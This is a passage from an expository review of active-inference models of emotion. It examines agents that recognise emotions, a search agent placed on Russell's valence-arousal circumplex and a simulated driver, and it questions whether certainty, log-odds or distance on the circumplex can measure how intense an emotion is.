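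Hinrichs and colleagues add another parameter, λ, for how strongly valence influences the choice of policy. If that influence is proportional to valence, λ and valence trade off as precision and G do, so we couldn't tell from an agent's behaviour how strong its valence was. They leave simulations of such agents to future work, and no results yet show which values of a, b or λ produce realistic emotions.

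The mirror agent of Bauermeister and Lanillos also has adjustable gains, but they affect how clearly the agent perceives its own state. When it looks in the mirror, the gain on its sense of its own facial expression rises from 0.001 to 5. Applied to the published probabilities, the lower gain gives the agent about a 33% chance of sensing its expression correctly, the same as guessing among three expressions, and the higher gain gives it a 98% chance. A second gain, for meta-awareness, controls how closely the expression the agent expects matches the mood it believes it is in. Setting this gain to 5 instead of 1 raises the match from about 58% to 99%.

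Both gains are closer to emotional awareness, the ability to identify one's own emotions, and neither multiplies the affective charge. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly separate this awareness from reactivity. In the run with high meta-awareness, the agent inferred that it was sad with such high confidence that it failed to detect when its mood improved to neutral.

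## Agents that recognise which emotion is present

The only task of the agent in *Simulating Emotions* is to identify its own emotion. Smith, Parr and Friston gave it four possible emotions (sad, afraid, angry and happy), and it gathers evidence about its body, urges and surroundings until it names one. A person does something similar when they notice a racing heart and an urge to leave, and conclude that they are afraid of the speech they are about to give.

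Smith, Parr and Friston divide an emotional episode into three processes. First, the body and mind respond to an event. Then the person perceives this response and interprets it as a particular emotion. Finally, the interpretation may enter working memory, where it can guide decisions. The simulation covers only the second process, so the agent receives the signs of an emotion as input. In the models of Joffily and Coricelli and of Hesp and colleagues, by contrast, the emotional signal comes from the agent's own updating.

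### Five cues with two levels each

The emotion is a hidden state that the agent infers from five cues. Three concern the body (valence, arousal and action tendency), and the other two are the situation and who is to blame for it. Each cue has two levels, and the table shows which level goes with each emotion. "Either" means that both levels are about equally likely.

| Cue | Levels | Sad | Afraid | Angry | Happy |
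|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | Pleasant, unpleasant | Unpleasant | Unpleasant | Unpleasant | Pleasant |
| Arousal | Low, high | Either | High | High | Either |
| Action tendency | Approach, avoid | Avoid | Avoid | Approach | Either |
| Situation | Social rejection, crowded event | Rejection | Either | Rejection | Crowded event |
| Blame | Self, other | Self | Other | Other | Either |

Smith, Parr and Friston warn against taking these pairings too seriously. They chose them mainly so that the emotions would overlap and be hard to tell apart.

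The pairings are also only probable. The precision of the likelihood mapping, which is different from policy precision, sets how reliable they are. At zero, every emotion predicts every cue equally, so the cues carry no information. At 2, the value in most of the simulations, only about 1% of happy trials include social rejection.

A trial has six time steps. The agent starts with no information, attends to one cue at a time, and can look at up to four before it reports an emotion. It then learns whether the report was correct, and it prefers to be correct. As in the T-maze, the agent gathers information first and acts on its preferences once little is left to learn.

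In one published trial, the agent found that its state was unpleasant, that someone else was to blame and that it was motivated to approach, and it reported anger. The next table shows its beliefs, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that every clear-cut cue is 99% reliable.

| Evidence so far | Angry | Afraid | Sad | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Unpleasant | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.3% |
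| Unpleasant, other to blame | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Unpleasant, other to blame, approach | 98.7% | 1.0% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

The agent also has a belief about how stable its emotions are. *Simulating Emotions* varied this belief and the precision of the mapping over sets of 30 trials. Accuracy was high when both were moderate and poor when either was very low. An agent that expects its emotion to change from moment to moment can't combine a cue it saw earlier with one it sees now. Smith, Parr and Friston connect this to borderline personality disorder, in which emotions are unstable and people often have trouble identifying them.

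### Learning the emotions from experience

The agent can also begin with four blank states and learn what each one predicts. In a simulated childhood of 200 trials, 50 for each emotion, it reached about 100% accuracy when both precisions in its environment were 2. Learning began to fail when the precision of the mapping fell to 1.5 or the stability of the emotions fell to 0.5.

Learning a fourth emotion after the other three was sometimes harder. Smith, Parr and Friston gave the agent 150 trials with three emotions and then 200 with all four. When the fourth emotion was anger or sadness, the agent learned it without much trouble. Adding happiness last disrupted what it had learned about sadness, unless the first stage was longer. When fear came last, the agent didn't learn it at all, because fear shares many cues with anger, which the agent had come to expect. In a typical mistake, it observed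 social rejection and someone else to blame, then reported anger without checking whether it was motivated to approach or avoid. The agent did learn fear after 100 trials containing only that emotion, though this temporarily disrupted what it had learned about happiness.

Childhoods dominated by one emotion did more lasting harm. In these runs the agent met one emotion 50 times as often as the others for 200 trials, then had 200 trials with new emotions. After a childhood of fear, one agent ended with 100% accuracy for fear and sadness, 45% for happiness and 0% for anger. After a childhood of sadness, another ended with 95% for sadness, 55% for fear and for anger, and 0% for happiness. The results varied a lot between runs, so the individual percentages mean little.

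These childhoods differ only in how often the agent was afraid or sad. Nothing in the model could make it more afraid on a given occasion, so a childhood of constant mild worry and one of constant terror would produce the same data. Smith, Parr and Friston suggest that the simulations could represent abuse or neglect, but the severity of abuse or neglect would surely matter as well as its frequency.

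The agent can also misread its emotions because of what it habitually attends to. Smith, Parr and Friston took agents that already knew all four emotions and made them 50 times more likely to attend to some cues than to others. Each agent then had ten trials per emotion.

| Habit of attention | Sad | Afraid | Angry | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation and blame | 100% | 10% | 100% | 60% |
| Valence and arousal | 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
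| Arousal and action tendency | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The cue table explains most of the errors. An agent that looks only at valence and arousal can't separate fear from anger, because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. The agent in the last row never recognised happiness because it didn't check how pleasant its trials were, although its happy trials were as pleasant as the other agents'.

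When the agents had these habits from the start, they learned fewer emotion concepts. The one that attended to arousal and action tendency learned two, roughly "approach" and "avoid". Smith, Parr and Friston propose that upbringing could produce such habits in people, for example when a culture discourages boys from paying attention to their feelings. They had no human data to test this, and they present the model as a proof of principle.

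### Recognising someone else's emotion

The same method should work for recognising other people's emotions, with faces and voices as the cues. In *An Investigation of the Free Energy Principle for Emotion Recognition*, Demekas, Parr and Friston (2020) describe how emotion-recognition devices might develop. Existing devices learn to classify photographs that people have labelled. A second generation would use active inference to decide where to look, and would smile or ask a question when the user's reaction was likely to reveal what the user was feeling. A third generation would share the user's model of emotion, so that person and machine each inferred the other's state. The paper includes no simulations of any of this.

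Horii and Nagai (2021), in *Active Inference Through Energy Minimization in Multimodal Affective Human–Robot Interaction*, tested a program that chooses which signals to attend to. They used 4,985 recorded utterances by ten actors and divided each into seven signals: the movements of each hand, the mouth, the cheeks and the eyebrows, and two sets of voice features. The program starts with one signal, predicts the contents of the others, and next selects the one that it predicts will make its overall interpretation most probable. Horii and Nagai argue that choosing signals this way is equivalent to minimising expected free energy.

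Choosing signals this way raised accuracy faster than taking them in random order. But even with all seven signals, the program named the right emotion only about 40% of the time. This was only somewhat better than always answering "frustration", which made up 26% of the utterances with one of the eight possible labels.

The network that combined the signals had learned without emotion labels. When Horii and Nagai plotted what it had learned, the main axis of variation seemed to follow the intensity of the expressions. Neutral, sad and fearful utterances were concentrated at the low end, while many of the other emotions were spread widely along the axis. So a recogniser can represent how strongly someone expresses an emotion separately from which emotion it is.

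The axis measures expression, though, and probably a narrow form of it. The inputs included hand speed and loudness of voice, so a quiet speaker who sat still would tend to score low whatever they felt. Fear's place at the low end is based on only 20 utterances. Demekas and colleagues also note that cultures differ in how intensely people gesture and speak, so a device would need to know the speaker's background before it could infer anything about the strength of an emotion.

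In *Emergent Communication for Co-constructed Emotion Between Embodied Agents via Collective Predictive Coding* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026), two agents learn shared names for emotions. Each agent receives sights, sounds and simulated signals from its own body. The agents take turns proposing a name, and the listener is more likely to accept one that fits its own internal state. Agents that communicated this way agreed more on their categories than agents that didn't communicate or that accepted names without this check. The communicating agents still reached agreement when their bodies reacted differently to the same events.

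That last result complicates comparisons of feelings between agents. Two agents can both learn to call an event "fear" even if one's body reacts much more than the other's, and the shared word would not reveal the difference.

Recognising an emotion also doesn't require having it. *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) is about agents that infer what another agent prefers, so it separates cognitive empathy, which is working out another's mental state, from affective empathy, which is sharing it. A device could infer with certainty that its user was terrified without having any state that resembled terror.

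### Arousal as a cue

In *Simulating Emotions*, the first candidate for intensity is the arousal cue, which has only two levels. The modeller chose that number and could raise it to ten, but the agent would still receive its arousal from outside. Pattisapu and colleagues instead compute arousal from the entropy of an agent's beliefs, and *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) infers it from a simulated driver's observations of movement.

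The two levels don't form a scale either, because the agent treats "low" and "high" as separate categories with no built-in order or distance between them. If the modeller swapped the two names throughout the table, the agent would behave the same way. Ten levels would have the same problem unless something else in the model ordered them.

Sadness in this model can come with low arousal (lying listlessly in bed) or high arousal (crying intensely), and the agent labels both "sad". In the angry trial, it never observed arousal, so if arousal were intensity, it would have identified anger without determining how intense it was.

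### Certainty about an emotion and its strength

Like the probability of the rat's valence state, the probability of an emotion measures certainty. The simulation keeps the emotion constant within a trial, so in the angry trial the agent was as angry at the start as at the end, but its probability of anger rose from 25% to almost 99%.

The probability an agent assigns to an emotion does not measure the emotion's intensity. Suppose one agent is 99% sure that it is mildly sad, and another is 60% sure that it is terrified rather than only startled. If probability measured intensity, the mild sadness would be stronger than the terror.

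Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. Unlike a probability, which cannot exceed 1, they have no upper limit.

| Belief | Probability | Odds | Log-odds in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrified | 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 0.41 |
| Mildly sad | 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |
| Mildly sad, after more evidence | 99.99% | 9,999 to 1 | 9.21 |

Using log-odds removes the upper limit but makes the comparison worse, because mild sadness would count as eleven times as intense as terror. More evidence for the same mild sadness would then double its measured intensity. An agent that kept checking a faint feeling could raise the log-odds indefinitely while only becoming more certain that the feeling was faint.

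In this model the log-odds have a limit, because the agent has only five cues. If it saw each cue once and all pointed to anger, it would be 99.5% sure, with log-odds of about 5.3. Doubling the precision of the mapping would raise the limit to about 9.9, so this limit also depends on a parameter setting.

Certainty about which emotion is present is not a reliable guide to its strength when several weak signals agree. Zhang and colleagues point out that their agents can combine a subtle facial expression with the voice and bodily signals to reach a confident interpretation. If three faint signals each made sadness 80% probable against a single alternative, multiplying them together would give 98%. In people, certainty may well be a rough guide to strength, because strong emotions are usually easier to recognise, as a scream is less ambiguous than a frown.

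The theory's account of the brain adds another way to confuse certainty about an emotion with its intensity. Smith, Parr and Friston associate the firing rate of a group of neurons with the probability of a state, and the neurons' membrane voltage with the logarithm of that probability. If this is right, rapid firing in neurons that represent sadness would indicate that the brain assigned a high probability to sadness, and a researcher who took it as a measure of how deep the sadness was would be mistaken.

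The precision of the likelihood mapping is no better as a measure of intensity, although it has no upper limit and is zero when emotions predict nothing. It describes how specific the agent's emotion concepts are, and in these simulations it stays the same for a whole run, whichever emotion the agent is in. Someone with a vague idea of how shame differs from guilt can still feel terrible. An agent with zero precision in this mapping would still receive cues that its state was unpleasant and its arousal high, but could not turn them into an emotion.

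### What graded emotions would need

To represent strength, the agent would need a hidden state for it, separate from the one for which emotion is present. Suppose strength runs from 1 to 5, with mild sadness and being slightly startled at 1 and terror at 5. The agent that is 99% sure of mild sadness then has an expected strength of about 1, while the agent that puts 60% on terror and 40% on being slightly startled has an expected strength of 3.4. Probability still measures how sure each agent is, but the agent that puts 60% on terror now correctly has the higher expected strength.

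The strength levels would need an order, which the arousal cue lacks. *Emergence of Social Reality of Emotion through a Social Allostasis Model* (Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, 2026) shows one way to provide an order. Its two agents each have an energy level and a body temperature, both ranging from 0 to 5, which actions raise or lower in steps. For example, eating adds 2 to energy, while warming up adds 1 to temperature and subtracts 1 from energy. A temperature of 4 is therefore closer to 5 than to 1 for the agent, because it takes fewer actions to reach 5.

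One agent initially prefers to be warm and the other to be cool, and neither can observe the other's preferences. They take turns proposing symbols that stand for actions, and an agent whose symbol is rejected shifts its preferences towards the results of the other's choice. Over time, their preferences converged on a temperature in between, and the symbols acquired shared meanings such as cooling down or eating. Nomura and colleagues regard these symbols as emotion concepts, which is a strong claim for a vocabulary of five actions.

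The model doesn't measure intensity, but the distance between an agent's bodily state and its preferred state would be a natural measure. This distance is zero when the agent has what it wants and grows in steps, up to a limit set by the scale. An agent that prefers a temperature of 5 can be at most five steps away. If compromise moves its preference to 3, it can be at most three steps away, so the compromise would also lower the worst discomfort it could have.

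A modeller could avoid a fixed number of levels by making strength continuous. Demekas and colleagues treat emotions as separate categories for simplicity, but suggest that a person's state could be a position in a continuous space. They add that the axes of this space could vary separately, which would let an agent be happy and disgusted at once. Representing mixed feelings with categories would quickly increase the number of states, since an agent that gave each of the four emotions its own strength from 0 to 5 would have to consider 1,296 combinations.

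A continuous variable for an emotion's strength need not have a maximum, but its units would be arbitrary unless it affected something else in the model, such as the agent's preferences. If each unit of fear lowered the log preference for a state by 2 nats, five units would lower it by 10, which is the gap between food and a shock in the maze of Hesp and colleagues. The agent would then give up more to escape stronger fear, and its behaviour would show how strong the fear was relative to its other preferences.

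The agent would also have to generate the strength itself. Smith, Parr and Friston expected the valence cue to come from changes in confidence about actions, but left that connection to later work. A modeller could use the size of the affective charge as a cue to strength, but a cue with a maximum level would stop responding to larger charges, much as the rat's belief about its valence does.

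## A searching agent placed on a map of valence and arousal

Pattisapu and colleagues simulate an agent searching for a lost object, and compute its valence and arousal from its preferences and beliefs rather than supplying them as input. They plot each moment of the search as a point on a map of valence and arousal, and propose that the point's distance from the centre is the intensity of the emotion.

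### Russell's circumplex

The map is the circumplex, which the psychologist James Russell introduced in 1980. Valence runs from unpleasant on the left to pleasant on the right, and arousal runs from low at the bottom to high at the top. Anger is in the upper left, depression in the lower left, excitement in the upper right and relaxation in the lower right. *Busemann energy-based attention for emotion analysis in Poincaré discs* (2026) describes the map as a disc on which emotions with opposite valence and arousal are at opposite points.

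The centre represents a neutral state, which *Evaluation of Generative Models for Emotional 3D Animation Generation in VR* (2025) defines as neutral arousal together with neutral valence. Neutral arousal is not the absence of arousal, so someone who is awake but not especially alert is near the centre, and someone almost asleep is near the bottom edge.

Pattisapu and colleagues prefer a map to a list of separate emotions because emotions shade into one another, as when anger fades into displeasure. A map also accounts better for odd findings, such as people mistaking the arousal of fear for attraction. But *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* (2026) notes that even the people who first proposed the map, known as the circumplex, have questioned it, particularly in clinical settings, where valence and arousal don't seem to vary independently.

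### Two equations and a distance

The first equation defines valence:

valence = utility − expected utility

Utility is the log preference for what the agent has just observed. Expected utility is the average log preference over the observations the agent predicted for that step. Valence is positive when things turn out better than the agent predicted, and zero when they turn out exactly as predicted, even if the outcome is bad.

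This is a reward prediction error that uses log preferences instead of rewards. So, unlike affective charge, it is positive when the agent receives an unexpected bonus that would have arrived whatever it did.

Arousal is the entropy of the agent's beliefs about hidden states after the observation. It is zero when the agent is certain of everything in its model. Pattisapu and colleagues base this definition on research that links arousal to uncertainty through activity in the amygdala, and they treat uncertainty as neither pleasant nor unpleasant in itself. Hinrichs and colleagues instead describe arousal as the "uncertainty and intensity" of a person's self-evaluations, which would make intensity part of arousal.

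The other two equations turn valence and arousal into a distance and an angle:

intensity = √(valence² + arousal²)

angle = tan⁻¹(arousal / valence)

The angle determines which emotion the agent has, and the distance determines how strong it is. A valence of −3 and an arousal of 2 give an intensity of 3.6. As written, the angle formula gives opposite emotions the same angle, because 2 divided by −3 equals −2 divided by 3. The simulation separates anger from relaxation, so it presumably uses the common version of the function that also takes into account the signs of valence and arousal.

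### The search and its five scenarios

Pattisapu and colleagues simulate an agent searching for a stationary object in a network of 13 locations. The agent can move only between connected locations. It always knows where it is and prefers seeing the object to not seeing it. When it is at the object's location, it has a 95% chance of seeing the object.

The five scenarios differ in whether the object is there and in what the agent believes at the start.

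| Scenario | Object | Starting belief | Emotional path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Present | It could be at any location | Alert, then calm |
| 2 | Present | It is probably at one location, correctly | Calm, then calmer |
| 3 | Present | It is probably at one location, wrongly | Calm, angry, decreasingly alert, relaxed, calm |
| 4 | Absent | It could be at any location or nowhere | Alert, then calm |
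| 5 | Absent | It must be at one of the locations | Alert, then alternately angry and depressed |

In the second scenario, the agent took the shortest path to the object and found it at the second time step, so its emotions changed little. In the third, it went to the wrong place and became angry when the object wasn't there. Its alertness then declined as it searched elsewhere, and when it found the object, its emotional state moved to nearly the opposite side of the map. Pattisapu and colleagues use this emotional trajectory to argue for including arousal, because valence alone would not show the gradual decline in alertness before the agent succeeded.

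The last two agents both searched for an object that wasn't there. The agent in scenario 4 had an extra hidden state for "not here" in its model, so each failed search was also evidence that the object was missing. It spent less time in very unpleasant states and ended up calm, which Pattisapu and colleagues interpret as resignation. The agent in scenario 5 had no such state. It grew calmer as it ruled out locations, then became angry or depressed again when the remaining ones were empty too. Its depression spiked around step 20 and its anger around step 26. Pattisapu and colleagues write at one point that every agent finished with low arousal, but they describe this one as finishing more aroused and "less at peace".

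### Strong valence requires surprise

Let D be the gap between the log preferences for seeing the object and for not seeing it, and let q be the chance of seeing it that the agent expected at that step. Success then has a valence of D(1 − q), and failure has a valence of −Dq. With D at 4, the values are:

| Expected chance of seeing the object (q) | Valence of success | Valence of failure |
|---|---|---|
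| 0.95 | +0.2 | −3.8 |
| 0.5 | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.1 | +3.6 | −0.4 |

An agent that expected to find the object feels almost nothing when it does, which is why the second scenario was so uneventful.

The values in each row average zero when weighted by the agent's own probabilities:

q × D(1 − q) − (1 − q) × Dq = 0

This holds for any number of outcomes, because expected utility is by definition the average utility that the agent predicts. An agent whose predictions are accurate therefore has an average valence of zero. If success comes with frequency r, the average is D(r − q). An agent that expected to succeed 10% of the time but succeeded 95% of the time would average +3.4 until it learned to expect more.

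The sharper the agent's preferences, the less surprise a given valence requires. With D at 4, a valence of +3.6 requires an outcome to which the agent had given only a 10% probability. With D at 40, an outcome with a 91% probability would be enough, but failure would then have a valence of −36.4.

### Why the agent in scenario 5 never settles down

A simplified search shows what causes the cycle. Suppose that D is 4 and that the agent visits each of the 13 locations once, starting with equal probabilities. An agent at the right location would miss the object only 5% of the time, so each failure makes the location just visited twenty times less probable relative to the unvisited ones. Probability becomes concentrated on the remaining locations, so each failure has a more negative valence than the one before. The first has a valence of −0.3, the twelfth −1.5 and the thirteenth −2.4.

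Arousal falls from 2.56 to about 1.6 nats by the twelfth failure, because the agent has few plausible locations left. Its valence is negative at that point, which together with the lower arousal puts it closer to depression on the circumplex. After the thirteenth failure, all locations are equally probable again and arousal jumps back to 2.56. High arousal with very negative valence is anger on the circumplex. The agent then starts searching again with the same beliefs it had at the beginning.

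The model now includes a "not here" state with the same starting probability as each location. The table shows the total valence for each complete search of the 13 locations.

| Search | Object may be absent | Object must be somewhere |
|---|---|---|
| First | −7.6 | −9.8 |
| Second | −1.8 | −9.8 |
| Third | −0.1 | −9.8 |

The agent that can believe the object is absent soon expects to fail, so failure no longer affects it much, while the other agent finds the tenth search as unpleasant as the first.

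The definition of valence puts a limit on how much displeasure the first of these agents can accumulate. If a is the probability it initially gives to the object being absent, then over an endless failed search

total negative valence ≤ D × ln(1/a)

Before the search, the agent's predicted probability of failing at every step is the product of (1 − q) over those steps. That product can't fall below a, because every look fails if the object is absent. Since q is never greater than −ln(1 − q), the values of q can't add up to more than ln(1/a).

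With D at 4 and a at 1/14, the limit is 10.6 nats. If the agent initially gave absence a one-in-a-million chance, the limit would be 55 nats. If a is zero, there is no limit. The displeasure can therefore go on forever only if the agent's model rules out the object's absence. The strength of the agent's preference only changes the size of each disappointment. Pattisapu and colleagues similarly write that rigid beliefs may prevent an agent from reaching calm.

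### What limits valence and arousal

Valence can't exceed the gap between the log preferences for the most and least preferred outcomes, which is D in the search task. The valence of a success can come arbitrarily close to +D if the agent thought success very unlikely. The lowest valence a failure can have is −0.95D, because even an agent that is certain of the location allows a 5% chance of missing the object. The limits on good and bad news are therefore nearly equal, unlike in affective charge, where good news for an agent with two policies could never exceed 0.28β. If the rat of Hesp and colleagues had this kind of valence, receiving food when it was certain of a shock would produce a valence of +10.

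The equation ties valence to the span, D, but the modeller chooses D. A preference of 98.2% for seeing the object gives a D of 4, and 99.995% gives about 10. At exactly 100%, not seeing the object has a preference of zero and D is infinite. Success then has infinite valence unless the agent was already certain of it, and the valence of failure is undefined. A program could avoid this by replacing the zero with 10⁻¹⁶, but this numerical safeguard would then limit valence, and so the strongest possible pleasure, to about 37.

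Arousal can't exceed ln N, where N is the number of hidden states. That is 2.30 nats for 10 states and 4.61 for 100. The agent always knows its own location, so only the object's location adds to arousal. With 13 possible object locations the maximum is 2.56, or 2.64 with the "not here" state. The limit rises slowly with N, and doubling it from its value at 100 states would take 10,000 states, whereas doubling D doubles the limit on valence.

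Pattisapu and colleagues don't report how strong a preference they used, although the balance between valence and arousal depends on it. *Graph worlds*, a demonstration of a similar search task in the active inference software library pymdp, has seven locations and a preference score of 1 for seeing the object and 0 for not seeing it. Valence therefore can't exceed 1, while an agent that has no idea where the object is has an arousal of 1.95. If intensity were distance from the origin, that agent would have a stronger emotion before it started looking than when it found the object, however unlikely success had been.

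Uncertainty can also come from things that don't matter to the agent. If its model includes ten coins in another room, which it can't see and doesn't care about, its arousal rises by 6.9 nats, more than twice the maximum for the 13 locations. An engineer could raise this measure of intensity without limit by adding more irrelevant unknowns to the model. The later model in *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* narrows the definition of arousal to uncertainty about collisions.

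Combining the two limits gives a maximum distance of 4.75 for 13 locations and a D of 4, but the agent can't reach both limits at once. In pymdp's demonstration, the agent can see the object only when they are at the same location. If the same is true in Pattisapu and colleagues' task, seeing the object removes all doubt about where it is, so arousal is zero and the distance stays below 4. When the agent fails, the distance can reach about 4.15, which happens if it was 92% sure of a location and considered the other twelve equally likely.

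It also follows that this agent could never be excited. Positive valence comes only from seeing the object, and seeing it would always reduce arousal to its minimum. The agent would only be relaxed in a situation where a person may well be elated, such as finding a lost passport an hour before a flight.

### How far calm is from the centre

Entropy is never negative, so the printed equations put every state in the upper half of the map. But the published results include calm, relaxation and depression, which are in the lower half. The agent can reach these states only if the arousal scale is shifted so that zero arousal corresponds to some positive amount of entropy.

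Pattisapu and colleagues say they "normalized the arousal component" when converting to polar coordinates, but they don't give a formula. One simple method would rescale entropy so that certainty becomes −1 and maximum uncertainty becomes +1. Neutral arousal would then be at half the maximum entropy, which is 1.28 nats for 13 locations.

A midpoint of this kind is a common choice. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026), which measures emotion in language models, uses an arousal scale from 0 to 1 and puts the neutral centre at 0.5 because that represents moderate arousal. Changing both scales to run from −1 to 1, or from 0 to 1, barely altered the arrangement of the emotions. But the centre moved to the new midpoint each time, so this doesn't show that the centre can be put at zero arousal instead.

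The next table compares the raw and rescaled distances for 13 locations, a D of 4, and an agent that never sees the object where it isn't.

| State | Valence | Entropy | Raw distance | Rescaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain, and nothing unexpected happens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Moderately uncertain, and nothing unexpected happens | 0 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0 |
| Completely uncertain, before searching | 0 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 1.00 |
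| Finds the object after expecting a 95% chance | +0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| Finds the object after expecting a 10% chance | +3.6 | 0 | 3.60 | 3.74 |
| Fails at a location it was 95% sure of | −3.6 | 1.97 | 4.11 | 3.65 |

After rescaling, complete calm is as intense as complete uncertainty, and a moderately unsure agent has an intensity of zero. The rescaled measure fails the requirement that intensity be zero when there is no emotion. Of the two strongest emotions in the table, the disappointment is more intense by raw distance, but the unexpected success is more intense after rescaling.

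The raw distance has a more sensible zero, but it also gives strange values for some states. An agent with no preferences always has a valence of zero, yet if it were completely uncertain about a hundred locations, its raw distance would be 4.61, higher than anything in the table. An agent in lasting misery that it fully expected would have a distance of zero.

The rescaled distance handles still grief better than the raw distance does. Suppose two agents both have a valence of −3, but one is still, with zero entropy, and the other has an entropy of 1.28 nats. Their raw distances are 3.00 and 3.26, so the still agent's grief counts as less intense. After rescaling, the distances are 3.16 and 3.00, so it counts as more intense. But the same rescaling also puts calm far from the centre, so no choice of zero for arousal fixes both problems.

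The choice of zero can also change which emotion the agent is assigned. Suppose an agent is 95% sure of a location and fails to find the object there, as in the last row of the table. Its arousal is 1.97 nats, above the midpoint, so it is angry. An agent that had been 99% sure would be slightly more disappointed, but it would still give that location a probability of 83%. Its arousal would be only 0.87 nats, below the midpoint and closer to depression. In the simplified search of scenario 5, arousal never falls below 1.58, so with this midpoint the agent would be angry throughout. The simulated agent did become depressed, perhaps because it had to pass through locations it had already searched or because the zero was somewhere else.

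Another result suggests that the method might have differed between runs. Pattisapu and colleagues report that the agents in scenarios 1 and 3 had equally positive valence when they found the object, but the agent in scenario 3 was considerably less aroused. If seeing the object settles where it is, both agents should then have zero entropy and so the same arousal. Their model may allow for false sightings, which would leave some doubt about the location, or the arousal scale may have been set separately for each run. If the scale was set separately, distances on the map could not be compared even between two copies of the same agent in different situations.

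Even with a fixed scale, the formula weights a nat of disappointment and a nat of uncertainty equally, with no stated reason to expect feelings to combine this way. If entropy is rescaled to run from −1 to +1, a nat of uncertainty counts for 0.78 with 13 locations and 0.43 with 100. Units are less of a problem for valence alone, because it depends only on gaps between log preferences, which also affect what the agent does.

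### Checking the distance against people

When presenting the equations, Pattisapu and colleagues state that distance from the origin represents intensity. In their discussion, they say more cautiously that only the raw radius "may correspond to the intensity of an emotion". They cite research suggesting that intensity is distinct from arousal, but the raw radius differs from arousal only when valence isn't zero. *Sense-Making phase transition framework for Affect* notes that people's arousal tends to rise as their valence becomes more intense, though the two remain distinct, so adding them may partly count the same thing twice.

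Pattisapu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare any of their results with human data. They rely on whether the emotions look plausible for the situation, and they describe the scenarios as simple and the range of emotions as narrow. Anger after looking in the wrong place seems plausible. But that plausibility is weak evidence about intensity, because it only concerns which emotion the agent has, and even the emotion can change depending on where the zero point for arousal is set.

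The emotions in this simulation also don't influence the agent, which would search the same way if nobody calculated its valence and arousal. Pattisapu and colleagues leave the effects of emotion on learning and behaviour to future work, but they suggest that more intense experiences should be easier to remember. Researchers could test this by having people search for a hidden object, fitting the model to their choices, and later asking which moments they recall. If the raw distance is the right measure of intensity, people should remember least about moments when they were certain and nothing unexpected happened, but if the rescaled distance is right, they should remember those moments better than ones when they were moderately unsure.

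## Valence and arousal in a simulated driver

Pattisapu and colleagues' agent moves between 13 locations one step at a time, whereas a driver has to plan several seconds ahead while positions and speeds change continuously. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) built an agent that does this and compared its braking and steering with people's. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*, by several of the same researchers, then adapted Pattisapu and colleagues' equations to compute the simulated driver's valence and arousal.

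### How the driver plans

The driver represents its beliefs about the other car as a set of samples, 75 in the 2025 version. Each sample is a possible position and speed, and the driver projects each one forward in time to get a possible future. It then scores a 30-step plan against its preferences: keeping its speed, staying in its lane, braking and steering gently, and avoiding a crash. While the plan looks good, the driver only adds a step at the end. Once enough evidence has built up against the plan, the driver makes a new one.

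The driver also expects other people to obey traffic rules, so it gives little weight to futures in which they don't. If they break a rule in nearly every possible future, it has to give those futures more weight. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) extended this to priority rules at intersections. The expectation helped two simulated drivers cross without conflict, but it could lead to a collision when one of them broke the rule.

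### Valence as a change in prospects

In the search task, valence compares a single observation with what the agent predicted. The driver's valence compares whole futures:

valence = (average value of current plan − average value predicted by last five plans) / time step

Value here means expected log preference. The averages cover only the future moments that all the plans share, which is 26 moments for plans of 30 steps. Using five earlier plans smooths out random variation from sampling. Because the values are for future moments, valence can turn negative seconds before a crash. This fits appraisal theories of emotion, in which feelings depend on how a person judges what is likely to happen.

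Dividing by the time step is meant to make valence independent of the step's length. This works for gradual changes. The last five plans are on average three steps old, so if the driver's prospects worsen at a steady rate, the current plan is worse than they predicted by the amount prospects decline in three steps. Dividing that amount by the step's length gives three times the rate of decline, whatever the length.

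It doesn't work for sudden changes. Suppose a car pulls out from behind a lorry and the average value immediately drops by 1 nat. The published times are all multiples of 0.2 seconds, so this example uses that as the time step. Valence starts at −5 nats per second and fades as newer plans, which already include the danger, replace the older ones. The table compares this with a driver that finds an escape plan worth 1 nat more than its old plan.

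| Time since the change | Valence after sudden danger | Valence after finding an escape plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | −5 | 0 |
| 0.2 s | −4 | +4 |
| 0.4 s | −3 | +3 |
| 0.6 s | −2 | +2 |
| 0.8 s | −1 | +1 |
| 1.0 s | 0 | 0 |

A time step of 0.1 seconds would double the first value to −10 and halve the time the reaction lasts. As with the speed at which free energy falls, the peak can grow without limit while the total over time stays the same.

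Over time, the danger adds up to −3 nats of valence and the escape to only +2. The formula evaluates the plan that was in effect before the driver chose a new one, so valence reacts to an escape plan one step late. By then, one of the five stored plans already includes the improvement. A driver that meets a danger and plans its way back to safety therefore ends up with a net loss, although its prospects are as good as before. If the formula stored only one plan, finding an escape would produce no positive valence. The paper doesn't discuss this imbalance, which comes from the timing of the calculation and not from a theory of relief.

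### Why arousal concerns only collisions

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* rejects the obvious way to adapt arousal, which is to take the entropy of the driver's beliefs about positions and speeds. The driver sees a near car more precisely than a distant one, so arousal would be highest for distant cars that pose no threat and lower for a car about to hit the driver.

The driver judges distance from the angle the other car takes up in its view, which is roughly the car's width divided by its distance. A fixed error in the angle therefore produces an error in distance that grows with the square of the distance. If a car approaches from 200 metres to 20, the error from a single look becomes a hundred times smaller, and the entropy falls by 4.6 nats.

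Entropy over continuous quantities also has no natural zero, a problem the paper doesn't mention. With position measured in metres, a bell-shaped belief about it has an entropy of 1.42 nats if the standard deviation is 1 metre and −0.88 nats if it is 10 centimetres. Measuring in centimetres instead adds 4.6 nats to both.

The paper instead computes arousal from the answer to one question, whether the driver will collide. If p is the probability of a collision, then

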